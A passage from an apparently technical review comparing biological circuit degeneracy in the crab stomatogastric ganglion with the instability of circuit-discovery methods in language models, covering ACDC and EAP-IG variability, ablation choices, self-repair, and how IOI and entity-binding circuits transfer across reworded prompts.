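Simulations also support this. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) describes 100 pyloric models with similar rhythms but different underlying currents. The models differed in how much random change they could withstand, but every one was more sensitive to changes within its neurons than to changes in its synapses. Tests that altered only the synapses would therefore overestimate the robustness of every model. Onasch and Gjorgjieva took 7,690 two-neuron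 models with closely matched timing and strengthened or weakened one type of ion channel at a time. They could infer part of the underlying balance of currents from the responses.

### Two mechanisms for one chewing rhythm

In all the pyloric examples, the circuit is the same and only the strengths differ. In the gastric mill, however, one set of connections can generate nearly the same rhythm by two different mechanisms, and researchers know both in detail.

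In this rhythm, the crab's teeth alternately protract and retract. The LG neuron fires during protraction, interneuron 1 (Int1) fires during retraction, and the two inhibit each other. An experimenter can start the rhythm by stimulating MCN1, a modulatory neuron like MCN5, or by bathing the ganglion in the neuropeptide CabPK. *Distinct Circuit States Enable State-dependent Flexibility in a Rhythm Generating Network* (Rodriguez, 2014) shows how LG is excited in each case.

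With MCN1, the timing depends on a feedback loop:

1. While LG is silent, MCN1 releases a peptide that gradually builds up an excitatory current in LG. This current is called I_MI.
2. I_MI becomes strong enough to overcome the inhibition from Int1, and LG fires.
3. LG inhibits the endings of MCN1, which then release less peptide.
4. I_MI fades, LG stops firing, and Int1 takes over again.

The concentration of CabPK in the bath stays constant, so this loop cannot set the timing. The peptide instead gives LG a second current, I_Trans-LTS, which slowly shuts off as it flows. Inhibition from other neurons lowers LG's voltage, which makes the current available again. When LG recovers from the inhibition, the current drives a burst and then shuts off.

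CabPK also activates I_MI, but here I_MI provides sustained background excitation and does not time the bursts. Both currents are necessary, since the CabPK rhythm stopped when Rodriguez used the dynamic clamp to cancel either one. I_MI therefore matters in both versions of the rhythm and is in the same neuron, but its role differs.

Powell, Marder and Nusbaum (2021) tested whether the two versions respond alike to each of two disturbances: the hormone CCAP, and stimulation of GPR, a sensory neuron that detects muscle stretch.

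CCAP has opposite effects on the speed of the two versions, according to *Degenerate circuits use distinct mechanisms to respond similarly to the same perturbation* (2020), a preprint of the study. It slows the rhythm in the MCN1 version by lengthening protraction, and speeds it up in the CabPK version by shortening retraction. In *Microcircuit Flexibility*, a lecture given before publication, Nusbaum (2019) reported that in 18 experiments on the CabPK version, CCAP shortened retraction (p = 0.014) and did not detectably change protraction (p = 0.55).

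The hormone CCAP activates I_MI in LG in both versions, even though it has opposite effects on their speed. The modelling study *Convergent neuromodulation onto a network neuron can have divergent effects at the network level* helps explain the MCN1 result. When LG fires, it reduces the release of MCN1's peptide but cannot reduce the amount of hormone in the surrounding fluid, so the current that CCAP adds persists and prolongs the burst. Someone who knew exactly what the hormone does to LG could not have predicted the rhythm's response without also knowing the mechanism around LG.

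GPR gave the opposite result. Stimulating it during retraction prolonged that phase in both versions, but through different synapses. In the MCN1 version, GPR inhibits the endings of MCN1, which delays the build-up of I_MI in LG. In the CabPK version, it inhibits LG directly. The recordings Nusbaum showed used 5 pulses a second for MCN1 and 10 for CabPK, so the responses match in kind but not necessarily in size. Puffs of serotonin, one of the transmitters GPR releases, also prolonged retraction in both versions, so applying serotonin alone would not have revealed the difference either.

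If Powell and colleagues had tested only GPR, the result would have looked like good evidence for a single mechanism. They knew there was more than one because they could identify every neuron involved and already knew how each version worked. They therefore urge caution about inferring how a circuit responds to a disturbance when its physiology is poorly defined.

Matching behaviour under test conditions does not establish that two circuits share a mechanism, and neither does a high faithfulness score on a language model's discovery prompts. Perturbation is a stronger test, but some results are more informative than others. If two circuits start out alike and respond differently to the same disturbance, they differ internally, whereas a matching response may mean either that they share a mechanism or that different mechanisms handle that disturbance in the same way. A matching response is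 informative only to the extent that the rival mechanisms would produce different ones, so an investigator has to choose the disturbance with particular alternatives in mind.

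## Why repeated searches return different circuits for the same task

Before researchers can attribute a difference between circuits to a change in context, they need to know how much circuits differ when the context stays the same. Suppose a circuit extracted from plain prompts and another extracted from the same prompts with instructions added have an edge overlap of 0.37. If two searches on plain prompts overlap by only 0.39, the instructions made almost no difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured overlaps of this size in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, without changing the task.

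### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a task with meaningless prompts. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. They varied only how common the words were in the models' training text, using four frequency bands and a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency.

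Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted the circuits with ACDC, a 2023 algorithm that works backwards from the model's output. ACDC replaces the signal on one edge at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt, here one in which other random words replace the five repeated words. If the model's output probabilities change by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge. The researchers ran three searches per condition, each on newly sampled prompts, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits (5 models × 5 conditions × 3 searches). In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band.

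The circuits look specialised if judged by structure alone. Two circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than two from different bands, and the difference is at most 0.032 but statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words are also bigger. These circuits transfer better too. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands reach 92.1% accuracy on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands reach 71.7% on the rarer ones. A researcher who ran one search per band could easily conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently.

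To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted the edges by how many of the five conditions had selected them. The edges selected in all five, which they call the universal core, recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. The edges selected in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model larger than 70M parameters.

That leaves little for the edges selected in a single condition to do. On their own, these edges gave an accuracy of zero. Added to the universal core, they helped, but they helped on the other bands almost as much as on their own:

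| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain on own band | Accuracy gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

An edge specialized for rare words should help mainly on rare words. These edges were also unstable, with about nine in ten appearing in only one of the three searches on their own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the mismatch "phantom specialization". The small remaining advantage on an edge's own band was no longer significant when they ablated with average values. It disappeared when they ablated with zeros, but this is weak evidence for the three largest models because zero ablation reduced their accuracy to near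 chance.

A further test did not use the extracted circuits. The researchers took the residual stream at the last position of a prompt from one band, swapped it into a run on a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model now gave the first prompt's answer. At the best layer, the four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band. However, the best layers were late ones, such as layer 23 of 24 in the 410M model, where the model has almost finished computing the answer. The swaps are therefore good evidence that the model represents the answer in the same format across bands, but weaker evidence that it computes the answer in the same way.

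### A control with two known rules

Finding no difference means little unless the same tests can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, selected by a cue at the start of the prompt. With one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a query token and copy the token after it. With the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised in training.

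Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not recall of the memorised table, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers had the opposite effect. The researchers therefore knew before searching for circuits that the two rules depended on different components.

In these six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their size alone. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

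The tests can therefore detect two well-separated mechanisms in a tiny network. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that the tests would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a pretrained model. Their method also includes or excludes each edge for all positions in the prompt at once, so the transfer test could miss the difference between two bands that use the same edge at different positions.

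The main result held on a second task, in which the model must choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject when a nearer noun has the opposite number. Edges specific to one frequency band transferred broadly, and the edges shared by most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models transfer was better in the opposite direction from the copying task. Those two patterns seem specific to the copying task rather than general effects of word frequency.

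### Testing components instead of edges

ACDC returns a list of edges, but many studies test circuits by their components. A source-level evaluation keeps all the outgoing edges of any component with at least one selected edge, while an edge-level evaluation carries the clean signal only along the selected edges. Suppose a head can send its output to 50 later components, and the search selects one of those edges. A source-level test also keeps the other 49, so the score partly reflects connections that the search rejected.

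Bayat Makou and colleagues found that source-level evaluation raised the universal core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the 70M model and by 85 in the 1.4B model, from 12% to about 97%. The largest model's core is badly incomplete at the level of edges, but its components are mostly the right ones, and their unselected edges supply what is missing. Source-level evaluation has less room to inflate the scores of the full circuits, which already score well at the edge level.

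A source-level test gives the same score to two circuits whose edges start from the same components, even if the edges themselves differ. Any comparison between contexts that uses this test could therefore miss a real change in how those components communicate.

### How small differences decide which edge survives

ACDC is a greedy algorithm: it decides on one edge at a time and never revisits a decision. Suppose edges A and B carry the same information, so the model needs only one of them, and ACDC removes any edge whose removal changes the output by less than 6 units. On one sample of prompts, removing A changes the output by 5 units, so ACDC removes it. Removing B would now change the output by 50 units, because no other edge carries the information, so ACDC keeps B. On another sample, removing A changes the output by 7 units, so ACDC keeps A. Removing B then changes the output by only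 5 units, so ACDC removes B. One circuit contains B and the other contains A, although the model did the same thing both times.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found signs of this process when they ranked the edges by EAP-IG. The universal core ranked well inside the cut-off for a circuit of the same size, but 59–84% of the edges specific to one band ranked beyond it. Chen and colleagues produced the effect directly by changing only the arbitrary order in which ACDC examined the heads within each layer of GPT-2. The resulting IOI circuits averaged 353 edges, with 174 edges appearing in all of them and 608 in at least one.

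Methods that score all the edges at once avoid the problem of order, but their scores are noisy. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they patched each edge to calculate its exact effect on each prompt, and even these effects varied widely between prompts. Gradient approximations added error, and the cut-off then turned small differences in average scores into different circuits.

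Some of that error is avoidable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identify a flaw in EAP-IG: using the average gradient treats an edge's signal as if it changed at a steady rate between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by the change that occurs in that step:

CEAP score = g₁ · Δz₁ + g₂ · Δz₂ + … + gₘ · Δzₘ

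Here Δz₁ is the change in the signal during the first step, and g₁ is the gradient at that point. Suppose a signal changes by 9 units in the first step, where each unit moves the output by 1, and by 1 unit in the second, where it has no effect. CEAP gives the true effect, 9 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 9, whereas EAP-IG gives 10 × 0.5 = 5. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on separate samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits generally overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and were about as faithful. Circuits for differently worded prompts still differed under CEAP, and Wu and colleagues attribute those differences to the model itself.

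*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a procedure that made repeated searches agree almost completely for image classifiers, with a mean overlap of 0.973 between runs. Such agreement does not show that the circuit found is the only good one. If circuits A and B were equally good, a procedure that always chose A would still return the same circuit every time.

How much the instability matters also depends on how the circuit is used. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), two searches for a circuit behind sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B found circuits with an edge overlap of 0.58. The vectors built from them to reduce sycophancy pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.97) because each was an average over many features, so the difference in edges mattered little for that purpose.

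### How the ablation helps define the circuit

Two researchers can also find different circuits because their ablations measure different things. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed this with Tracr models. These are tiny transformers that researchers compile from a written program instead of training, so the algorithm is known exactly.

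One of these models reports, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. Its attention head receives information about position along an edge from the input. This information is the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's signal with its value from another prompt changes nothing, and the edge is left out of the circuit. Setting the signal to zero (zero ablation) removes the information, so the edge is included. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct and used it to test three search algorithms that swapped in values from other prompts. All three seemed to fail, but they recovered the reference circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the reference circuit.

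Miller and colleagues found the same sensitivity in the hand-built IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%. Its score ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on whether they ablated components or edges, which values they substituted, and whether they treated token positions separately. Ablating edges raised the score here, so a stricter definition of the circuit doesn't always lower the score. Scores also varied greatly between prompts under a single method, so a good average can hide many prompts on which the circuit doesn't match the model.

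In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven such choices together for IOI in GPT-2 small, using only options found in published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. The pairing of ablation method and corrupted prompt type accounted for nearly 79% of the variation in circuit size. The circuit lay mainly in the early layers in 48% of cases and mainly in the late layers in 44%. Two researchers using defensible settings could therefore contradict each other about where the same model does the same task.

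### Components that take over when others are removed

Ablation can also change the computation it is meant to measure. The Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit are one example, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model recalling facts. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the logit of the model's top answer, then ablated the layer and measured how far that logit fell. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although it should be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of input.

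This happened because later layers had adjusted. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 caused those in layer 20 to contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some later MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. The compensation was partial, and it was unexpected because the developers had trained this model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups. Later papers include *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

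Self-repair can cause a circuit search to discard an important head. If a head contributes 3 logits and a backup restores 2 of them whenever the head is missing, ablation gives the head a score of only 1, which may be too low to keep it. Once the search has discarded the head, the backup becomes important and stays, so the final circuit relies on a mechanism that the intact model hardly uses.

### One computation or several mechanisms

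When two searches return different circuits, the two lists of edges may describe the same computation in different ways, as in the example of A and B, or the model may contain two mechanisms that can each produce the output. The difference matters for an audit because only a second mechanism could respond differently from the first in deployment.

Several different circuits can often meet the current criteria for a good circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 that performed the task perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activity.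 The circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each.

Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network also failed to identify a single explanation. Researchers tried two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. A language model is far larger than these toy networks but also learns far more tasks, so these results do not indicate how many explanations to expect for one of its behaviours.

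Bayat Makou and colleagues favour the view that the different circuits for their copying task describe a single computation, and the core those circuits share is good evidence for that. Chen and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with theirs, argue that language models contain several mechanisms for a task, all active in normal operation. Their main evidence is the pair of accurate IOI circuits that share few edges. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a large network must contain many dissimilar sets of edges whose contributions add up to almost the same result. The proof explains why such circuits exist, but it applies equally to sets of edges that never function as a unit in the model.

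Mahale's results are evidence against treating all the circuits for a task as interchangeable. Pairs of circuits agreed on whether the model would answer correctly for 60% of prompts, almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were unrelated (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A third of these circuits had only 10 edges and performed little better than guessing, but kappa stayed below 0.05 even among the largest, most accurate ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78–93% between their circuits in the four larger models, but they don't correct for chance agreement. If errors were unrelated, two circuits that are each right on 88% of prompts would agree on 79%, and two that are each right on 96% would agree on 92%, so their case depends on the transfer tests rather than on this agreement.

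Bayat Makou and colleagues compare the variety of circuits to biological degeneracy. The comparison supports a warning against inferring a difference in function from a difference in structure, but it does not establish that a language model has several mechanisms for one task. The two versions of the crab's chewing rhythm occur under different chemical conditions, and biologists identified the currents that drive each one. But two IOI circuits may be two selections from the same activity in the same run of the model.

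Some other cases offer better evidence of parallel mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work on Llama-2 7B in which several pathways wrote the answer simultaneously during step-by-step reasoning, each drawing on a different part of the text. They propose testing the circuits a search returns by ablating several of them in the full model. If two circuits are independent mechanisms, the model should still perform the task when only one is ablated and fail when both are.

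Chen and colleagues ran part of this test when they removed the first of their two IOI circuits from GPT-2. This left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but the remaining network chose the right name only 46% of the time, roughly chance. The second circuit can do the task when the rest of the network is switched off, but it did not do so when only the first circuit was removed. Either the 96 edges the circuits share are essential to both, or activity elsewhere in the network interferes with the second circuit. Either way, the second circuit is not an independent mechanism that can do the task in the otherwise intact model.

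## What happens to a circuit when the prompt is reworded

Two searches on the same kind of prompt can return different circuits, so finding a different circuit after rewording the prompt is weak evidence that the model's mechanism has changed. Running the old circuit on the new wording, or checking what each head does on that wording, is more informative. Researchers have tried both tests on IOI and several other tasks, and their conclusions range from the model reusing the whole circuit to it using separate mechanisms for different wordings.

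### A circuit that outperforms its model

Wang and colleagues' account of the IOI circuit makes a testable prediction. If the circuit discards any name that occurs twice, it should fail when both names do. Nainani and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small on 200 prompts of each of three kinds:

- Base IOI: the usual sentence about John, Mary and a drink, in which only "John" occurs twice
- DoubleIO: the same, with "Mary was happy" inserted before John gives the drink
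- TripleIO: the same again, with "Mary sat on a bench" inserted as well

On DoubleIO, the rule leaves no name to output. On TripleIO, "Mary" is the most repeated name, so a circuit that suppresses repetition should output "John". Yet the model gives "Mary" the higher logit in both cases, and the original circuit does so by an even larger margin. The table gives the logit differences and Nainani and colleagues' faithfulness score, which is each circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

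| Prompts | Model | Original circuit | Ratio | Re-extracted circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.895 | – | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.285 | 1.62 | 0.77 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.586 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The original circuit owes its success to the ablation. Nainani and colleagues call the effect "S2 Hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject, here "John". On a DoubleIO prompt it works as follows:

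1. In the full model, the heads that detect repetition respond to both names. Duplicate Token Head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0) and Induction Heads 5.5 and 5.9 treat the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary" about equally.
2. S-Inhibition Head 8.6 therefore splits its attention between the two repeated names. It steers the Name Movers away from both, and the model's preference for "Mary" weakens.
3. The original circuit has a path into the repetition detectors only from the second "John", because no other name repeats on base prompts. Testing the circuit means replacing everything outside it with average values, and this erases the information that "Mary" repeats too.
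4. Inside the isolated circuit, head 8.6 attends to the second "John" more than twice as much as to the second "Mary". The Name Movers avoid "John" and output "Mary".

In effect, the experimenter's ablation determines which name the circuit rejects. The problem can't show up on base prompts, because they contain only one repeated name.

Results from Rai and colleagues fit this explanation. One of their IOI variants is almost identical to DoubleIO, except that the extra sentence has Mary talking on the phone. When they scored GPT-2 small's edges by direct patching, the circuit from ordinary IOI prompts had a faithfulness of 0.95 on this variant, close to the 0.92 of the variant's own circuit. They fill the ablated edges with values from a corrupted copy of the prompt, which changes the second "John" to a random name but keeps both mentions of "Mary". Their ablation therefore preserves the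 information that Nainani and colleagues' ablation erases. This may not be the only reason for the better match, since their circuits keep 5% of the model's edges and are probably more complete.

The circuits that Nainani and colleagues re-extracted from the longer prompts show how the model handles those prompts. They keep all the original heads. The DoubleIO circuit adds 10 edges to the original 110, and the TripleIO circuit adds another 10, which gives the edge overlaps of 92% and 85%. The extra edges carry the repeated "Mary" to the Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads. This lowers the circuit's performance on the task, bringing it closer to the model's.

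The model still has to choose between two repeated names. Two S-Inhibition Heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may explain why the model usually answers correctly. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit also do better when "Mary" comes first, and Previous Token Head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name is first. The evidence for head 2.2's role comes mostly from its attention pattern, and Nainani and colleagues leave the details to later work.

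### One circuit for each prompt

Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt, which avoids the averaging that can hide differences between prompts. They wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The first clause names the right answer first in the ABBA order ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave...") and the subject first in the BABA order. They traced circuits in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, using the prompts that each model answered correctly.

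Their method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly raise the right answer's logit and works backwards. For each attention head in the trace, it looks for the earlier activity that made the head attend where it did:

1. List what every earlier component wrote at the two token positions involved.
2. Split each contribution by direction. A head compares positions along a limited number of directions in the residual stream, and one component writing along one of these directions counts as one signal.
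3. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal adds to the head's attention. Remove the signals in that order until the attention falls below a threshold.
4. Keep the removed signals as edges of the circuit, and repeat the procedure for the heads that sent them.

The trace needs only one run of the model and no corrupted version of the prompt. It also doesn't depend on ablating everything outside a circuit, so S2 Hacking cannot arise. Its main limitation is that it stops at MLP blocks and doesn't trace what caused them to write a signal.

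Franco and colleagues then computed the overlap between every pair of circuits, counting two edges as the same only if they used the same direction, and grouped similar circuits with a clustering algorithm. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster, with no clear grouping by wording inside either. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording, with little sign of grouping by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, they tended somewhat to separate by name order, but several clusters contained different name orders and wordings.

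The clustering algorithm had no information about the templates, and each template appeared with many different names, places and objects. In the two smaller models, the clusters still correspond to templates, which random variation in the search is unlikely to explain.

Comparing circuits only by which heads and MLP blocks they contain gives the least distinct clusters. Comparing their edges gives clearer clusters, and comparing the direction each edge uses gives the clearest. The circuits therefore differ more in what their heads receive than in which heads take part.

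Name Mover Head 9.9, for example, belongs to both of GPT-2 small's clusters, but the signals that reach it at the final word point in largely different directions (their cosine similarity is negative). In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, which helps draw head 9.9's attention to that name. In the ABBA order, the answer is the first item, so the same mark would point to the wrong name, and head 9.9 relies instead on more general cues about parallel structure.

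These descriptions of the signals are less reliable than the measured difference between the signals. A language model wrote each description from examples, and a language model also judged whether the description fitted strong examples better than random text. By that test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M, and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

Translation, a more drastic kind of rewording, gave a similar result. Franco and colleagues traced 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese through the multilingual model mGPT. Most of the same heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages, but the signals differed. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing the most. The more two languages differed grammatically, the more their circuits tended to differ (r = 0.83), although four languages provide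 only six pairs.

Franco and colleagues showed that circuits from different clusters differ, but they didn't test whether a circuit from one cluster works on the prompts of another. Rai and colleagues ran that test for name order in GPT-2 small. With direct patching, the BABA circuit scored 0.93 on ABBA prompts, slightly better than the ABBA circuit's 0.87. The ABBA circuit scored only 0.54 on BABA prompts, compared with the BABA circuit's 0.94. This could be because the model uses an extra mechanism on BABA prompts, such as the "second item" signal, which a search on ABBA prompts would miss.

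### Transfer between versions of a task

Rai and colleagues ran this kind of test on a much larger scale. They took four tasks and wrote 32 variants that keep the task but change its complexity, syntax or subject matter:

- IOI, with two or three names, an extra sentence, a different name order, a passive verb, or letters in place of names
- Entity binding, in which a prompt lists objects and boxes ("The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H...") and asks what one box contains, with changes to the number of objects, the position of the right one, the punctuation or the labels on the boxes
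- Addition, with two or three numbers, in symbols or in words
- Sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names and must match two, three or four earlier items to do so

They extracted a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG from 600 prompts, keeping the top 5% of edges, and tested it on 200 held-out prompts of another variant. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model could not do well enough. The test compares the transferred circuit with the one extracted from the new variant:

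shortfall = faithfulness of the new variant's own circuit − faithfulness of the transferred circuit

A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds a noise floor. To set the floor, Rai and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test prompts and measured how far a circuit's score on its own variant moved by chance. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither:

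| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task.

The largest losses came from changing which box the prompt asks about. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with eight objects in the list, the circuit from prompts about the first object scored 0.80 on its own prompts and between 0.68 and 0.89 on prompts about each of the second to seventh objects. On prompts about the eighth object it scored 0.27, while the circuit extracted from those prompts scored 0.93. Most of the loss therefore came at the end of the list, although Rai and colleagues describe transfer as weakening with distance. All three entity-binding pairs that failed in both directions also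 involve the eighth object. The last object comes just before the question, so the model may have a special way of finding it, though Rai and colleagues didn't test this.

The paper's strongest evidence for separate mechanisms is failure in both directions, where neither circuit accounts for the model's behaviour on the other variant. Four of the seven cases are clear. One is in Llama, where the circuits for the first and eighth objects scored 0.52 and 0.79 on each other's prompts, compared with 0.91 and 0.97 for the dedicated circuits. The other three are the switch from names to letters in IOI, which failed both ways in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit, and the letter circuit scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. Direct patching gave much the same result. The letter prompts also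 change more than the labels. They call the two people "Person X" and "Person Y" and stop just before the final letter, so the answer follows a word that has occurred before, which could activate heads that continue repeated sequences.

The remaining three cases are weaker, because the transferred circuit still worked well in one direction. In Qwen, for example, the eighth-object circuit scored 0.96 on prompts about the third object. This counts as a failure because the third object's own circuit scored 1.08, even though 0.96 is closer to 1, the score of a circuit that matches the model.

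The same feature of the test affects the one-way results. The shortfall counts a higher score as better, so a circuit can never fail by overshooting. By this rule, the original IOI circuit would transfer successfully to TripleIO, where it was 2.6 times as strong as the model. A circuit can also fail simply because the search produced a poor one. Qwen's circuit for lists of three objects scored only 0.41 on its own prompts. It scored 0.44 on lists of eight, which counts as a failed transfer because the dedicated circuit for those lists scored 1.06.

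Rai and colleagues suggest that transfer is one-way either because one variant's mechanism includes the other's or because the two mechanisms partly overlap. The three-object circuit suggests a third possibility, that the model uses the same mechanism on both variants and one of the searches found less of it. Rai and colleagues' noise floor can't rule this out, because it measures variation in the test prompts but not between searches. The result can also depend on the search method. In GPT-2 small, circuits found with EAP-IG transferred only one way between ordinary IOI prompts and prompts with the extra sentence about Mary, but circuits found with direct patching transferred both ways.

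Comparing the circuits' edges gives a similar result. Two circuits extracted from separate halves of the same variant had an edge overlap of 0.58. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, so by this measure one-way pairs differ barely more than two circuits from the same variant. Only the pairs that failed both ways had a noticeably lower median, at 0.45.

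### Circuits extracted from several kinds of prompt

A circuit found on one wording may miss part of what the model does on another. Including many wordings among the discovery prompts should produce a circuit that is faithful to all of them, but that circuit may not describe any single computation. Rai and colleagues showed this with their half-and-half mixture of arithmetic and entity binding. The resulting circuit was faithful to both tasks, but the search had pooled two circuits into one list of edges. Of those edges, 28% also appear in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

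The result was starkest in GPT-2 small, where the circuit for sequence completion scored −0.47 on IOI, worse than ablating every edge, and the IOI circuit scored 0.24 on sequence completion. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on each. Even when IOI made up only 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit recovered 88% as much of the model's IOI performance as the IOI circuit did.

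Pooling doesn't always happen. With the cruder EAP method, the mixture of arithmetic and entity binding in Llama produced a circuit that scored 0.71 on arithmetic and 0.08 on entity binding, so the circuit mostly covered arithmetic. But with EAP-IG, none of the ten mixtures that Rai and colleagues tried scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks.

The paper proposes sorting the prompts before searching for circuits. Its method scores every edge on each prompt separately, groups prompts that rely on similar edges, and extracts one circuit per group. It separated different tasks completely. It also largely separated the two variants in each of the seven pairs that had failed to transfer either way. All of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant. The groups' circuits clearly specialised in different variants in four of these seven pairs,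 while random groups produced a comparable boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more distinct than random ones. This is further reason to doubt that most one-way transfers reflect two separate mechanisms, although the method may be too weak to detect subtle differences.

### Changing the sentences, the answers or the lead-in

IOI and entity binding prompts have a single right answer. When a task has many acceptable answers, a circuit can be specific to its discovery prompts in more ways. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for circuits that determine whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, a person should follow "The victim was examined by the", but a thing should follow "The victim was blinded by the". They scored four models by the average logit of more than 400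 nouns of each kind, and extracted circuits that recovered at least 85% of the effect.

The circuits often remained accurate when either the sentences or the nouns changed, but not when both did. With new sentences from an existing test set and the same nouns, the circuits for GPT-2 small, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B chose the right kind of noun 70–95% of the time, but Qwen 3 4B's did so only 33% of the time. With the original sentences and the nouns replaced by names of people and things, accuracy was 69–89%. With both changed, accuracy fell to 5–52%, although the full models still scored 84–94%.

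Search noise explains little of this. Repeated searches on the original task gave circuits that overlapped by 0.8–1.0, whereas new circuits extracted for the names overlapped with the originals by only about 0.4–0.7. Qwen's circuit was by far the smallest, with 1.74% of the edges compared with 7–13% in the other models. Punzo and colleagues suggest that its small size may have made it more sensitive to new sentences.

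The context before an output can matter even when the output is identical. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, and Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, produced the same loops in two ways. In the natural condition, Pythia-1.4B fell into a loop after the opening of an ordinary text. In the copying condition, the prompt contained only the looping phrase, written twice. Mahaut and Franzon measured how strongly each attention head's output favoured the next word of the loop over the most likely alternative.

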